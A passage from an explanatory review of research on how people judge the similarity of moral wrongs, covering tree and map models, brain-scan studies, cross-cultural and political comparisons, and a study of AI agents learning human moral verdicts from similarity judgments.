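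The two trees can be tested against each other where they disagree. For example, moral foundations theory suggests that purity violations are a better sign of disrespect for authority than unfairness is, while the new tree implies the reverse. Landy and Bartels tested eight such comparisons. The results significantly favored the new tree in all four that involved liberty, but in only one of the four that involved purity. None significantly favored moral foundations theory. Liberty violations are therefore distinct from the other wrongs even after accounting for frequency, but the evidence for purity is weak.

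The strongest results for the new tree come from tasks that don't correct for how common each kind of wrong is. In one, participants learned of two wrongs by the same person and estimated how likely a third was, and 96 percent gave answers that fitted the new tree better than moral foundations theory. But whenever the new tree predicted the higher estimate, the third act was one of the more common kinds of wrong, while moral foundations theory predicted higher estimates only for violations of liberty or purity. Someone who judged only by frequency would therefore have given answers that fitted the new tree better. In the experiment with baselines, the new tree fitted 62 percent of participants better, and the median correlation with its predictions was .044, compared with .45 in the task with two wrongs. The two analyses differ in other ways, but frequency probably explains much of the drop.

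The name of the big category is also uncertain. Landy and Bartels called it "obedience to rules" in an earlier version of the work, *Inductive Ethics* (2016). They later chose "propriety", partly because it also suits etiquette, and they describe the label as tentative. "Common wrongs" would fit about as well.

These findings don't refute moral foundations theory, as Landy and Bartels acknowledge. The theory is about what people value, whereas the participants predicted what others would do. A person may think cruelty far worse than rudeness and still take rudeness as a warning sign. *Representations of moral violations* treats the theory as an account of why people differ in which acts they count as wrong at all. In *Volkswagen moral psychology*, an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the theory's defenders make a similarly modest claim. They argue only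 that the mind is partly prepared to moralize five or more kinds of social concern, and they accuse critics of misrepresenting the theory as one of five isolated mental modules.

The same distinction limits what we can learn about similarity from the study. People may expect a heavy drinker to smoke even if they don't think drinking resembles smoking. Landy and Bartels chose predictions over similarity ratings because we mostly want to know about other people's virtues to predict their behaviour.

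### When is a tree better than a map?

Landy and Bartels also drew maps of the same percentages. With ordinal scaling, the stress was .08 in two dimensions and .04 in three, so they preferred the three-dimensional map. But lower stress is a poor reason to add a dimension, and eight points are too few even for two dimensions. With interval scaling, the stress in two dimensions was .16, which may be no better than noise for eight points, judging by Borg's random tables. The maps also set liberty, purity and non-moral acts apart, but this doesn't independently confirm the tree, because both come from the same percentages.

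A tree suits items that fall into kinds and subkinds, as animals do. In a perfect tree, if two items join before a third, the third must be equally related to both. Purity is almost equally related to care and fairness (37 and 35 percent), but not to care and liberty (37 and 28 percent), even though those two also join before purity does.

A map represents items that differ by degree better than a tree does. Suppose four thefts are of $100, $200, $310 and $430, and the dissimilarity between any two is the difference in dollars. Clustering joins the two smallest thefts and then the two largest, which gives a tree with two branches that a researcher might call petty and serious theft. Yet the $310 theft is closer to the $200 theft than to the $430 one. The boundary between the branches isn't in the data, and appears only because the procedure always produces a tree.

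Attributes that vary independently cause a different problem for trees. For example, the acts might be a lie that gets someone killed, a harmless lie, a killing done openly, and a harmless insult made openly. A map can show lying on one axis and killing on the other, but a tree has to divide the acts by one attribute first, so either the two lies or the two killings end up on different branches.

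Maps have the opposite weakness. If wrongs come in several unrelated kinds, a two-dimensional map will place some of them close together because it has no room to keep them all equally far apart. A plane can hold only three points at equal distances from each other, so six equally unrelated kinds of wrong would need five dimensions.

The attributes that Reid and Happaney found, such as harmfulness and forgivability, vary by degree, so a map suited them. Landy and Bartels took the tree as a working assumption, and their choice of acts favored it because they kept only acts that people had clearly assigned to a single foundation. In everyday life one act can be wrong in several ways at once, and *What makes people think action morally wrong*, another article from the same society, reports that people can judge an act this way. A politician who takes a bribe is being unfair, disloyal and dishonest,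 so the act doesn't fit on any single branch.

A researcher who doesn't want to assume either structure can fit both and check which better predicts pairs left out of the fitting.

### How the choice of acts shapes the result

In 2015 Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that researchers had misunderstood purity because of the examples they used. Studies typically compared ordinary, serious harms with "impure" acts that were milder and much stranger. People may react differently to the impure acts because they are weird rather than because they are impure.

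Landy and Bartels solved half of this problem by making all their categories equally wrong. They couldn't also make the categories equally frequent and still have enough acts, and in their final set the rarer acts tended to be weirder (frequency and weirdness correlated at −.86). Their purity violations include writing erotic poetry about one's cat. If people set such acts apart from queue-jumping, we can't tell whether they are thinking of purity or of how bizarre the acts are. A better test would include common purity violations, such as sex outside marriage, and strange harms, such as damaging a neighbour's garden gnomes with acid. Purity would be a real category if people grouped the impure acts together regardless of how strange they were.

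By using acts that were equally wrong, Landy and Bartels also largely ruled out severity as a dimension before they collected any data. Reid and Happaney included genocide, and severity may explain several of the attributes they found. Both studies could be right about the acts they used, but we can't infer from either one which features matter most among wrongs in general.

Landy and Bartels point out that their study has no category for dishonesty, because moral foundations theory doesn't have one, although people regard honesty as central to good character. If lies had been included, they might have joined the propriety category or formed one of their own.

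### Do people have fixed moral categories?

All these methods assume that people have a stable mental arrangement of wrongs that researchers can uncover. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, doubt this. They think people form moral categories when they need them, much as a traveller forms the category "things to pack into a suitcase", and that what belongs in a category depends on the person's purpose. In their view, a category seems fixed only because frequent use has made it a habit.

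The theory builds on Lawrence Barsalou's research on how context changes what people notice about ordinary objects. In one experiment, people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading that someone had used one when a boat sank than after reading that one was well worn. They knew the fact in both cases, but only the sentence about the boat made it relevant. In the same way, someone asked how similar two wrongs are might consider danger if they have just read about a shipwreck, or dishonesty if they have just read about a fraud.

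There is some evidence that moral judgments change like this. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) shows that they can reverse completely when people do a different task. In two experiments in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), people learned new moral rules from feedback on their decisions, and their preferences shifted towards the rules when applying them led to utilitarian choices (those with the best overall outcome). These studies concern decisions and verdicts, so they don't show that similarity judgments are equally unstable.

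A theory that allows for so many influences risks explaining any result after the fact. But McHugh and colleagues do make one useful prediction, that people who have often had to think about a kind of wrong should sort it more consistently than people who haven't. If that is right, a map of lies and thefts should be fairly reliable, while a map of Peterson's solvent bans and rocket launches should depend more on how the researcher asks the question. To test this, researchers could ask one group which wrongs deserve similar punishment and another which wrongs the same person would commit, then check whether unfamiliar acts change position between the two maps more than familiar ones do.

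### Comparing wrongs in the brain

Brain scans offer a check that doesn't rely on what people say about similarity. For *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) scanned 39 adults while they read 48 short stories about wrongs and 12 neutral ones. Half of the wrongs were harms, either physical, such as poisoning, or psychological, such as insults. The other half were purity violations, either incest or contact with something disgusting, such as drinking human blood.

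The researchers analysed brain activity in one small sphere of grey matter at a time. In each sphere, they correlated each story's activity pattern with every other story's, which gave a table of similarities like the ones used to make moral maps. They then tested where stories of the same category had similar patterns. Stories about harm had similar patterns in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, whether the harm was physical or psychological. Stories about purity violations had similar patterns in a wider network that included part of the left frontal lobe. Within the purity category, stories about incest resembled one another in largely different regions from stories about disgusting contact.

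Ratings of the stories produced much the same division. Separate groups of about 50 Americans rated the wrongs on features such as disgust, weirdness and harm to others, and the participants in the scanner rated how wrong each one was. When a clustering program divided the 48 wrongs into two groups based on these ratings, it separated harm from purity with one error. With four groups, it separated incest from disgusting contact almost perfectly but mixed physical and psychological harms. So purity may be two categories, which neither moral foundations theory nor the tree of Landy and Bartels allows for.

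The stories have the same bias that Gray and Keeney described. On average, people found both kinds of purity violation weirder than both kinds of harm. They also rated intentional contact with something disgusting much less wrong (2.4 on a four-point scale) than physical harm (3.7). Twelve stories about incest share a subject and much of their vocabulary, which could make brain activity similar even in a reader who never thinks about purity.

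It is no easier to say what a brain region represents than what an axis represents. Harms produced similar activity in the precuneus, but similarity in how much an act harmed others predicted similar activity there only weakly, with a coefficient of .08. Similarity in how much an act made people think about the physical surroundings was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of .37. Wasserman and colleagues accept that the region's link to these features may be unrelated to its role in representing harm. They also caution that the features overlap, so one may be a proxy for another.

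They found that adding a feature's ratings to their statistical model improved its fit, but so did adding the same ratings in scrambled order, in all 100 attempts. They therefore counted a feature only if the real ratings improved the fit more than the scrambled ones did. Researchers who name the dimensions of a moral map could do the same by shuffling the ratings among the acts and checking how much of the variance in ratings position on the map then explains. On a map with three dimensions, position would explain on average about 5 percent of the variance in random ratings of 56 acts, and 33 percent with ten acts.

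The scans can't show that people would sort immoral acts into harm and purity without being prompted, because Wasserman and colleagues chose those categories in advance and looked for matching patterns. But the scans are public, so other researchers could test whether stories that produce similar brain responses are also stories that people rate as similar, using the same 48 stories and without sorting them into categories first.

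## Whether countries and political groups share a map

Most of the moral maps described so far come from Americans. Nobody seems to have collected similarity judgments of the same moral cases in two or more countries and compared the resulting maps. The evidence on whether other groups would produce the same map is therefore indirect.

The study closest to a direct test used abstract values such as freedom and tradition. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz groups such values into ten types arranged in a circle. Neighbouring types, such as power and achievement, serve similar motives, while opposite types, such as achievement and benevolence, conflict. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (2018), Coelho, Hanel and colleagues asked 111 people in Britain and 69 in Brazil to rate the similarity of all 45 pairs of types. Ordinal scaling turned each country's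 ratings into a two-dimensional map, with a stress (misfit) of .04 for Britain and .05 for Brazil. After rotation, the British map correlated at .89 with Schwartz's circle and the Brazilian map at .92.

The researchers compared each map with the circle but not with the other map. Two maps that correlate this strongly with a third must correlate with each other at .6 or more, which is higher than random maps of ten points usually reach. The actual figure is probably much higher. In another task, 167 British students and 86 Brazilians placed 57 individual values on Schwartz's two dimensions. According to the theory, the British put eight values on the wrong side and the Brazilians nine. Four values were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance, so the two countries also share some departures from the theory.

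This agreement is partly about what words mean, since both groups read the same short definition of each of the ten types before they rated anything. People who agree that freedom is unlike conformity may still disagree about whether a ban on headscarves resembles a ban on smoking.

### Similarities and verdicts can come apart

Most of the other evidence comes from verdicts, or from ratings of one case at a time. Such data can't show whether two groups share a map. Suppose people in three villages, Ash, Birch and Cedar, judge how wrong four acts are, from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (very wrong). They then rate how similar the acts are, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 7 (very similar):

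| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How wrong is it?* | | | |
| A man lies to his sister about an inheritance | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| An adviser lies to a client about losses | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| A man neglects his sick mother | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| A nurse neglects a sick patient | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| *How similar are they?* | | | |
| The two lies; the two cases of neglect | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The two acts against relatives; the two acts at work | 2 | 2 | 6 |
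| The two remaining pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ash and Birch have the same map, because both group the acts by what the person did, but they disagree about whether lying is wrong, and their verdicts correlate at −1. Ash and Cedar have identical verdicts, but people in Cedar group the acts by who was wronged, and the two villages' similarity ratings correlate at −.14. A factor analysis of verdicts would give the same result in Ash and Cedar, because it depends only on which verdicts rise and fall together. The two villages would differ when people have to treat like cases alike. If a court fines the adviser, people in Ash will expect it to fine the man who lied to his sister, and people in Cedar will expect it to fine the nurse.

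Verdicts are still some evidence about maps. People probably judge how similar cases are partly by how wrong each one is, as Forsyth and Pope's students seem to have done. If so, when two groups agree on how wrong many acts are, their maps will tend to share at least the direction for wrongness.

### Liberals and conservatives

According to moral foundations theory, liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The main evidence for this comes from a questionnaire about abstract principles. Two political scientists used concrete cases instead. For their study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States in February 2022. It showed each person six pairs of wrongs from a set of 74 and asked which wrong in each pair was worse. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had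 taken off work, and another man left his dog out in the rain as a punishment.

The researchers gave every wrong a severity α and assumed that people's choices depend on the difference between two severities. If we ignore the option "about the same", the model is

log [P(i is worse) / P(j is worse)] = αᵢ − αⱼ

They then let the severities differ between political groups. The severities for the left and the right correlated at .94 in Britain and .91 in the United States. The correlation between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States was .82. Between the two extremes in Britain it was .63, but few people there place themselves at the extremes, and the true value could be anywhere from .26 to .89. Whatever their politics, people on average considered violations of care, fairness and purity worse than violations of loyalty and authority.

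In April 2023, 2,321 other Americans compared items from the questionnaire in the same way. This time the correlation between liberals and conservatives was only .37, and between the two extremes it was .05. The researchers suggest that liberals and conservatives talk about morality differently but judge particular acts in much the same way. Part of the contrast is statistical, because the 74 wrongs differed far more in severity than the questionnaire items did in importance, and a wider range raises a correlation even if the groups disagree just as much. But the political differences themselves were also smaller for the concrete wrongs, except on loyalty.

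The researchers deliberately chose wrongs with no political content. They argue that party loyalty might have shaped the answers if they had asked about abortion. That is a good reason to leave abortion out of a test of moral foundations theory, but a map that covers actual political disputes would have to include it, and left and right might then agree less.

These results make it likely that left and right share a direction of severity on their maps, but they provide little evidence about the other dimensions. The foundation a wrong violates explained only 38 percent of the differences in severity in Britain and 31 percent in the United States, so people could agree on severity while sorting the wrongs into quite different kinds. When Forgas mapped perceptions of crime, they varied with people's politics, but the relation may have been weak, so his finding is compatible with a mostly shared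 map.

### Agreement about which arguments apply

The best indirect evidence comes from asking people why someone might hold an opinion. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) asked 568 Americans questions from a national survey, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder. After each answer, participants saw a list of arguments, one for each of eight concerns, including harm, violence, fairness and liberty. They ticked the arguments that applied to their own answer, then those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. A concern's applicability to an opinion is the share of people who ticked its argument for that opinion.

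The researchers collected the same data from 903 people in Britain, 223 in Israel and 294 in Brazil. To compare two groups' scores, x and y, they used a measure that equals 1 only if the scores are identical:

agreement = 2sₓᵧ / [sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here sₓᵧ is the covariance of the scores, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one group ticks more arguments overall.

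Even two samples from the same population would not agree perfectly, so the researchers pooled each pair of groups, split the pool at random a thousand times, and calculated the average agreement between the two halves.

| Groups compared | Agreement | Average for random splits |
|---|---|---|
| American liberals and conservatives | .93 | .941 |
| British left and right | .86 | .874 |
| United States and Britain | .92 | .965 |
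| United States and Israel | .90 | .962 |
| United States and Brazil | .85 | .958 |
| Israel and Brazil | .85 | .948 |
| Americans for and against each opinion | .82 | .853 |
| Brazilians for and against each opinion | .53 | .723 |

Political groups within a country differed barely more than random halves did. Countries differed somewhat more, especially when one of them was Brazil. Brazilians with opposing opinions also disagreed noticeably about which arguments apply. Vartanova and colleagues describe their agreement as only slightly lower than in the United States and Britain, but .53 is well below .723. The comparison between countries covers only the 27 questions that appeared in both the American and British surveys, so it may have missed issues on which Israelis or Brazilians think differently.

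If we treat two opinions as similar when the same arguments apply to them, each group's scores form a map with eight dimensions, and the maps of American liberals and conservatives are nearly the same. These scores are closer to similarity judgments than verdicts are, because people described both sides of each question whether or not they agreed with them. But arguments are an imperfect measure of similarity too, since someone may tick "someone is killed" for both abortion and the death penalty and still find the two very different. The researchers also chose the eight concerns, so the scores can't reveal a missing dimension that matters to only one group.

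Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people agree on which arguments apply but disagree about which matter most. In terms of individual differences scaling, liberals and conservatives would then share a map but give its dimensions different weights, so they might still treat a new case differently.

### Japan, Iran and Korea

Several studies from Asia have looked for structure in moral judgments within one country. For *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, Shirai and Watanabe (2024) wrote roughly 150 short episodes describing violations and roughly 150 describing good acts. In a 2021 survey, 1,555 people in Japan rated how relevant the episodes were to each of five moral foundations, from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers then clustered the episodes by these ratings. The good acts formed three clusters, one high in care, one in loyalty and authority,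 and one in loyalty and fairness. The violations formed only two, one low on all five foundations and one high on all five. The researchers infer that people distinguish good acts by kind but judge violations mainly by how immoral they are.

Their averages don't fully support this. Harmful acts scored 77 percent for care and 48 percent for authority, while disrespectful acts scored 46 percent for care and 62 percent for authority. So people did distinguish between kinds of violation, and the program's two clusters captured only the largest split.

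When Shirai and Watanabe repeated the study in 2024 with 1,265 people, they got three clusters of violations, one of them high in harm, and four clusters of good acts. They suggest that the end of the pandemic emergency may have changed people's judgments. But the average morality rating for each of the five kinds of violation changed by at most 0.1 points on a nine-point scale. More likely, the number of clusters is sensitive to small changes in the data. In 2021 the program found six clusters of good acts in women's ratings and two in men's, and in 2024 it found four in each.

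The researchers also suggest that Japanese raters may have linked fairness with loyalty because their culture is collectivist, but we can't tell without ratings from another country. Landy and Bartels's American participants also expected unfair people to be disloyal, and some of the Japanese fairness episodes mentioned companies or families, which could make anyone think of loyalty.

For *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues translated 150 everyday scenarios from an American study into Farsi, such as one about lending money to a struggling musician, and dropped four that didn't fit Iranian culture. In Tehran, 25 university-educated staff from two hospitals rated each remaining scenario on 13 scales. A factor analysis of ten of these scales gave the same three factors as in the United States, which the researchers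 call norm violation, intention and social affect. The exception was the scale for how social a scenario is. It belonged clearly to social affect in the American data, with a loading of .76, but its loading in Tehran was only .34.

The published loadings can be compared more exactly with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of loadings are proportional. It is .96 for norm violation, .96 for intention and .82 for social affect. By the usual convention, values of .95 or more mean that two factors are the same, and values below .85 mean that they are not even fairly similar. So the norm violation and intention factors reappeared in Tehran, but social affect did so only roughly.

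These factors group rating scales, not scenarios. They show that scenarios rated as more illegal also tend to be rated as more harmful and less morally appropriate in both countries. Iranians and Americans could share that pattern and still disagree about which acts are illegal or harmful, and so about which acts resemble each other. When Yazdanpanah and colleagues grouped the ten categories of scenario instead, they found only two groups, one containing honesty and compassion and the other containing the eight categories of wrongdoing. They had no American result to compare this with.

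The Korean study mapped cases by how people feel about them. In *Beyond Choice* (Kim and Park, 2025), 23 people from a university community read 16 scenarios and rated ten emotions for each, such as anger, fear and calm. In half of the scenarios, someone offered them money, sometimes as a share of a sum that the other person wanted to divide. In the other half, they drove a runaway train towards workers tied to the track and could divert it, though sometimes this would kill a single worker on the other track. The other scenarios in each half involved no such conflict.

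For each pair of scenarios, the researchers correlated each person's emotion ratings and averaged the correlations across people. They used scaling to turn these averages into a three-dimensional map of the scenarios, which they rotated to match the three features they had varied. One dimension correlated at .97 with whether a scenario was about money or lives, and another at .78 with whether it involved a conflict. The third correlated at .35 with how unfair the offer was or how many workers were at risk, which was not significant. An even split of the money lay near the offers without conflict. Diverting the train to an empty track, which harms nobody, was associated with fear and anxiety.

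Train accidents unsurprisingly feel different from offers of money, and Kim and Park looked for the features they had built into their scenarios. Two scenarios can also feel alike without being morally alike. But one of their tests would be useful for comparing countries. They trained a program on the emotion ratings of 22 people, and it predicted better than chance which of the remaining person's scenarios were about money and which involved a conflict. Training a program on Koreans' ratings and testing it on Brazilians' would show whether the same pattern holds in another country.

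### A study that would settle the matter

A direct study would need cases that people in every country can understand. Translating existing cases introduces a bias, because even a perfect translation keeps the original writers' choice of cases. Hopp and Bakker, for example, translated 120 descriptions of moral violations from English into Dutch and tested them on Dutch participants. Dropping scenarios that don't fit a culture, as the researchers in Tehran did, removes some of the cases on which that culture is most likely to differ.

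People in each country should therefore contribute cases of their own. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, people in Brazil, India and Britain listed situations where they considered a particular value important. Researchers could ask for wrongs in the same way, then have everyone judge a mixed set. Some material already exists, because Shirai and Watanabe have published English versions of their episodes and marked those that depend on Japanese or other Asian names and customs. If people in two countries agree about the translated cases but not about the contributed ones, the earlier agreement was probably due to how the translated cases were selected.

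Researchers also have to translate the question. Behaviour that Mandarin speakers call *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral", seems to overlap largely with behaviour they call *bu wenming*, or "uncivilized". Chinese and American raters asked to judge similarity "from a moral point of view" might therefore be answering different questions. Asking some people in each country to judge similarity without mentioning morality would show how much the word affects their ratings.

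Rating every pair of 30 cases would take too long, and ordinary card sorting is too coarse for comparing individuals. In *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean*, speakers of the two languages sorted 30 emotion words four times, into 3, 6, 11 and 14 groups. For each person, every pair of words started with one point. Each time the person put both words in the same group, the pair gained as many points as there were groups in that sort. Scores ran from 1 for pairs never grouped together to 35 for pairs always grouped together. This gives a graded table of similarities for each person, which individual differences scaling requires.

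The researchers would fit one map to everyone's answers and check whether the stress values are higher for people from one country. If they are, those people either answered less carefully or use a dimension that the shared map lacks. Fitting a separate map for that country and testing it on pairs left out of the fitting would help to tell which. If the stress values are similar, the researchers can compare how much each country stretches each dimension. They should also collect verdicts, so that they can tell Ash from Birch. And they should recruit similar people in every country, since comparing hospital staff in Tehran with students in Texas can't separate the effect of nationality from that of occupation.

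The last step is to test whether people from different countries differ more than people from the same one. Individuals agree so little about moral similarity, as the engineering students showed, that averages alone would be misleading. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at .25 if they come from the same country and at .20 if they don't. With k people in each country, the two countries' averages then correlate at

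k × .20 / [1 + (k − 1) × .25]

With 200 people in each country, the correlation between the two countries' average ratings is .79. The averages of two random halves of the pooled sample would correlate at about .98, so the countries clearly differ. But the difference is small compared with the differences between individuals. The average of a person's own country would account for 25 percent of the variance in that person's ratings, and the other country's average would account for 16 percent.

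## An agent that learns verdicts from human-like similarities

Similarity judgments have mainly been used to describe how people see moral cases, but an AI system could also learn from them. Someone who scolds a household robot for taking a child's candy doesn't want to repeat the lesson for everything else it could steal. If the robot judges similarity as that person does, it can apply the one verdict to other thefts. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) used 50 everyday acts to test whether software with more human-like similarity judgments learns people's verdicts better and chooses fewer bad acts while it learns.

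Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems agree on which items are similar. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, had already studied it in computer vision by comparing 491 image-recognition models with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. The most human-like models were the best at learning new kinds of image from a few examples, and they handled unusual pictures, such as sketches, better. But the least human-like models also learned better than those in the middle.

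To explain this, they imagine a teacher who describes a new object only by answering questions of the form "is it more like this object or that one?" If the learner's own similarities would give the opposite answer with probability ε, the number of answers the learner needs grows by a factor of

1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

The factor is 1.9 for ε = .1 and 8.4 for ε = .3. At .5, no number of answers is enough. Above .5 the factor falls again, because a learner that knows it is usually wrong can reverse every answer. But probably few image models disagree with people more often than they agree, so it remains unclear why the least human-like ones did well.

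### From similarities to predictions

Wynn and colleagues gave each agent a kernel, which is a table of similarities from which an agent can extrapolate. Their theory uses this rule:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the verdicts the agent already knows, K contains the similarities among the acts with known verdicts, and K* contains the new act's similarity to each of those acts. The result, ŷ, is the predicted verdict on the new act. The raised T and −1 mean matrix transpose and inverse.

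Suppose verdicts run from −3 (very wrong) to 3 (very good). A robot has learned that stealing a wallet scores −2 and lying to one's boss scores −1, and it puts the similarity of these acts at .2. Each act has a similarity of 1 to itself. Multiplying K⁻¹ by y turns the two verdicts into weights of −1.875 and −0.625. Now the robot considers forging a receipt to get money from the firm, which has a similarity of .6 to both acts. It multiplies each weight by the similarity and adds up the results:

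.6 × (−1.875) + .6 × (−0.625) = −1.5

If the robot had put both similarities at .2, it would have predicted a nearly neutral verdict of −0.5 for forgery and might have tried it.

An equally large error in the similarity between the two known acts distorts the prediction less. If the robot puts that similarity at .6 instead of .2, the prediction changes only from −1.5 to about −1.1. Wynn and colleagues derive the same result for any number of known acts, assuming that the new act is equally similar to all of them. The similarities between new acts and known ones therefore matter most, and Peterson's method also relies on them.

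The robot predicts a verdict of zero for any act that resembles nothing it knows. Zero means neutral on this scale, so the robot treats unfamiliar acts as harmless. On a scale from 0 (very immoral) to 100 (very virtuous), the same rule would make it treat them as terrible, unless the programmer first subtracted the average verdict. The choice of default verdict could matter a great deal for safety, and similarity data can't determine it.

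The rule also has a version of Tversky's problem, because it treats similarities as covariances, and some covariances limit what others can be. If Cuba has a similarity of .9 to both Jamaica and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least .62. If people rate their similarity as .1, the formula for the uncertainty of a prediction about Cuba, 1 − K*ᵀK⁻¹K*, gives an impossible variance of −0.47. Human ratings may contain such triplets, and a programmer would then have to adjust the table of similarities before using it.

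### Simulated verdicts

At each step of the experiments, an agent was offered ten random acts, chose one and received a verdict on it. It had to choose good acts to score well, but also try unfamiliar ones to learn about them. The agents balanced the two by Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a random guess for each act from its estimated range of plausible verdicts, then picks the act with the highest guess.

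Wynn and colleagues first ran over 2,300 simulations with 50 imaginary acts. They made up a verdict for each act and counted two acts as similar if their verdicts were close. To make an agent's similarities less accurate, they replaced some or all of the verdicts with random numbers before calculating them. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the agent's similarities and the correct ones. Across three learning algorithms, alignment correlated at .65 to .75 with the average verdict on the acts the agent chose, and at −.70 to −.80 with the number of immoral acts it chose.

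The agents were almost bound to succeed, because the correct similarities came from the verdicts they had to learn. Agents with poor similarities did worse than agents that ignored similarity, which is a more informative result. A designer who isn't sure that a system's similarities are at least roughly human-like might do better without them.

Rank correlation also misses some differences that affect predictions. If the robot in the example halved all similarities between different acts, its alignment would still be a perfect 1, but its prediction for forgery would be −0.8 instead of −1.5.

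### Fifty everyday acts

For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues took 50 scenarios about justice from ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models share people's moral judgments. They rewrote the scenarios as acts an agent could choose, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride or buying a cup of coffee.

Wynn and colleagues recruited 400 English-speaking Americans online. Half rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people for each value. The morality group, for instance, rated how ethical each act was. Each person in the other half rated how similar the acts were in 140 pairs, which gave about 23 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings.

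According to the paper's appendix, Wynn and colleagues asked people "how similar the actions are" and didn't mention morality. Raters could therefore count two acts as similar just because both involved a taxi. The experiment tests whether similarity in general helps an agent learn verdicts. Ratings of moral similarity might help more, but nobody seems to have tried them.

The agents got their similarities from 20 language models. For the 16 embedding models, the similarity of two acts depended on the distance between their embeddings. Wynn and colleagues asked the other four, which were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how "related" two concepts were from 0 to 1. People had instead judged how similar the acts were. Opening a café and buying coffee at one, for example, are closely related but not very similar.

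The models' similarities correlated with people's at only .06 to .40, with GPT-4 highest. Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain these low correlations, because averages of 23 ratings would have a reliability of about .87 to .90 even if these raters agreed with each other as weakly as Verheyen and Peterson's students. The different question may have lowered the correlations for the four GPT models. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results whether a current model could replace human raters.

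Embeddings can also mix up different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) subtracted the embeddings of words such as "unethical" from those of words such as "ethical" to find a direction for moral goodness, and did the same for good grammar. The two directions correlated at .58 in a GPT embedding model. An agent that relied on such embeddings might mistake a badly written description for a description of a bad act.

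In each run, an agent spent 1,000 steps learning about 25 of the acts. The similarities stayed fixed, and the agent learned only how to get from them to verdicts. It then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 acts without learning anything further. Wynn and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each language model.

### More human-like agents mostly did better

The table shows how strongly a model's alignment with people correlated with the average rating of the acts the agent chose and with the number of bad acts it chose (those people had rated below 50).

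| Value | Rating, new acts | Bad acts, new acts | Rating, while learning | Bad acts, while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | .63 | −.69 | .36 | .14 |
| Integrity | .61 | −.51 | .23 | .22 |
| Loyalty | .60 | −.56 | .35 | .10 |
| Social status | .55 | −.66 | .13 | −.19 |
| Compassion | .53 | −.56 | .33 | .13 |
| Popularity | .45 | −.58 | .24 | −.20 |
| Honesty | .41 | −.29 | .08 | −.12 |
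| Fairness | .35 | −.34 | .15 | −.18 |
| Enjoyability | .23 | −.22 | .31 | −.15 |
| Difficulty | −.24 | .22 | .13 | −.17 |

Agents with more human-like similarities did better at choosing among new acts on every value except difficulty. The results also support the theory's claim that similarities between learned and new acts matter most. For morality, the rating of the chosen new acts correlated at .77 with alignment on those pairs, but at only .50 with alignment on pairs of learned acts.

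The evidence that human-like similarities make learning safer is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad acts while they were learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more acts rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. That would be an improvement despite the higher count, because a rude demand and a theft each count as one bad act, but they give no figures for the worst acts. When they measured alignment only on the acts an agent was learning about, three of the four correlations between alignment and bad acts became slightly negative.

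Wynn and colleagues report that all the correlations except those for difficulty are significant, with p-values below .0001. But with 20 models, a rank correlation has to reach about .45 to be significant even at the 5 percent level. The p-values must therefore treat each of the 100 runs per model as a separate observation. Repeated runs with the same model's similarities don't tell us much about whether more human-like models do better in general. With a threshold of .45, the correlations for new acts would be significant for six of the ten values, and none of those for the learning phase would be. That threshold may be too strict, because averaging each model's runs first would probably have produced stronger correlations. The ten values aren't ten independent tests, since all of them use the same acts and similarities, and people who find an act compassionate probably also think that it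 shows integrity.

Wynn and colleagues also tested each model separately, by mixing its similarities with people's and gradually increasing the human share. The agents' performance improved for every model, on both new and learned acts. So human similarities contain information that helped the agents and that the models' similarities lacked.

Difficulty is a more serious exception than Wynn and colleagues suggest. They say alignment had no significant effect on choosing new acts by difficulty, but the correlation of −.24 is about as strong as the .23 for enjoyability, which they count as significant. If anything, more human-like models did worse. They suspect that people disagree about what is difficult, so the ratings don't reflect a shared view. Yet agents that used people's own similarities did quite well, choosing new acts with an average difficulty of 66, compared with 43 for agents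 that used the control similarities described below. Human similarities therefore contain information about difficulty, but it is unclear why language models with more human-like similarities didn't have more of it.

### The control on text length

To check that human similarities aren't simply good for learning anything, Wynn and colleagues had agents learn something trivial: the number of characters in an act's description, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They also made a kernel in which two acts were similar if their descriptions were about equally long. "Bad" again means a score below 50:

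| Similarities based on | Score to learn | Average score, while learning | Bad acts, while learning | Average score, new acts | Bad acts, new acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
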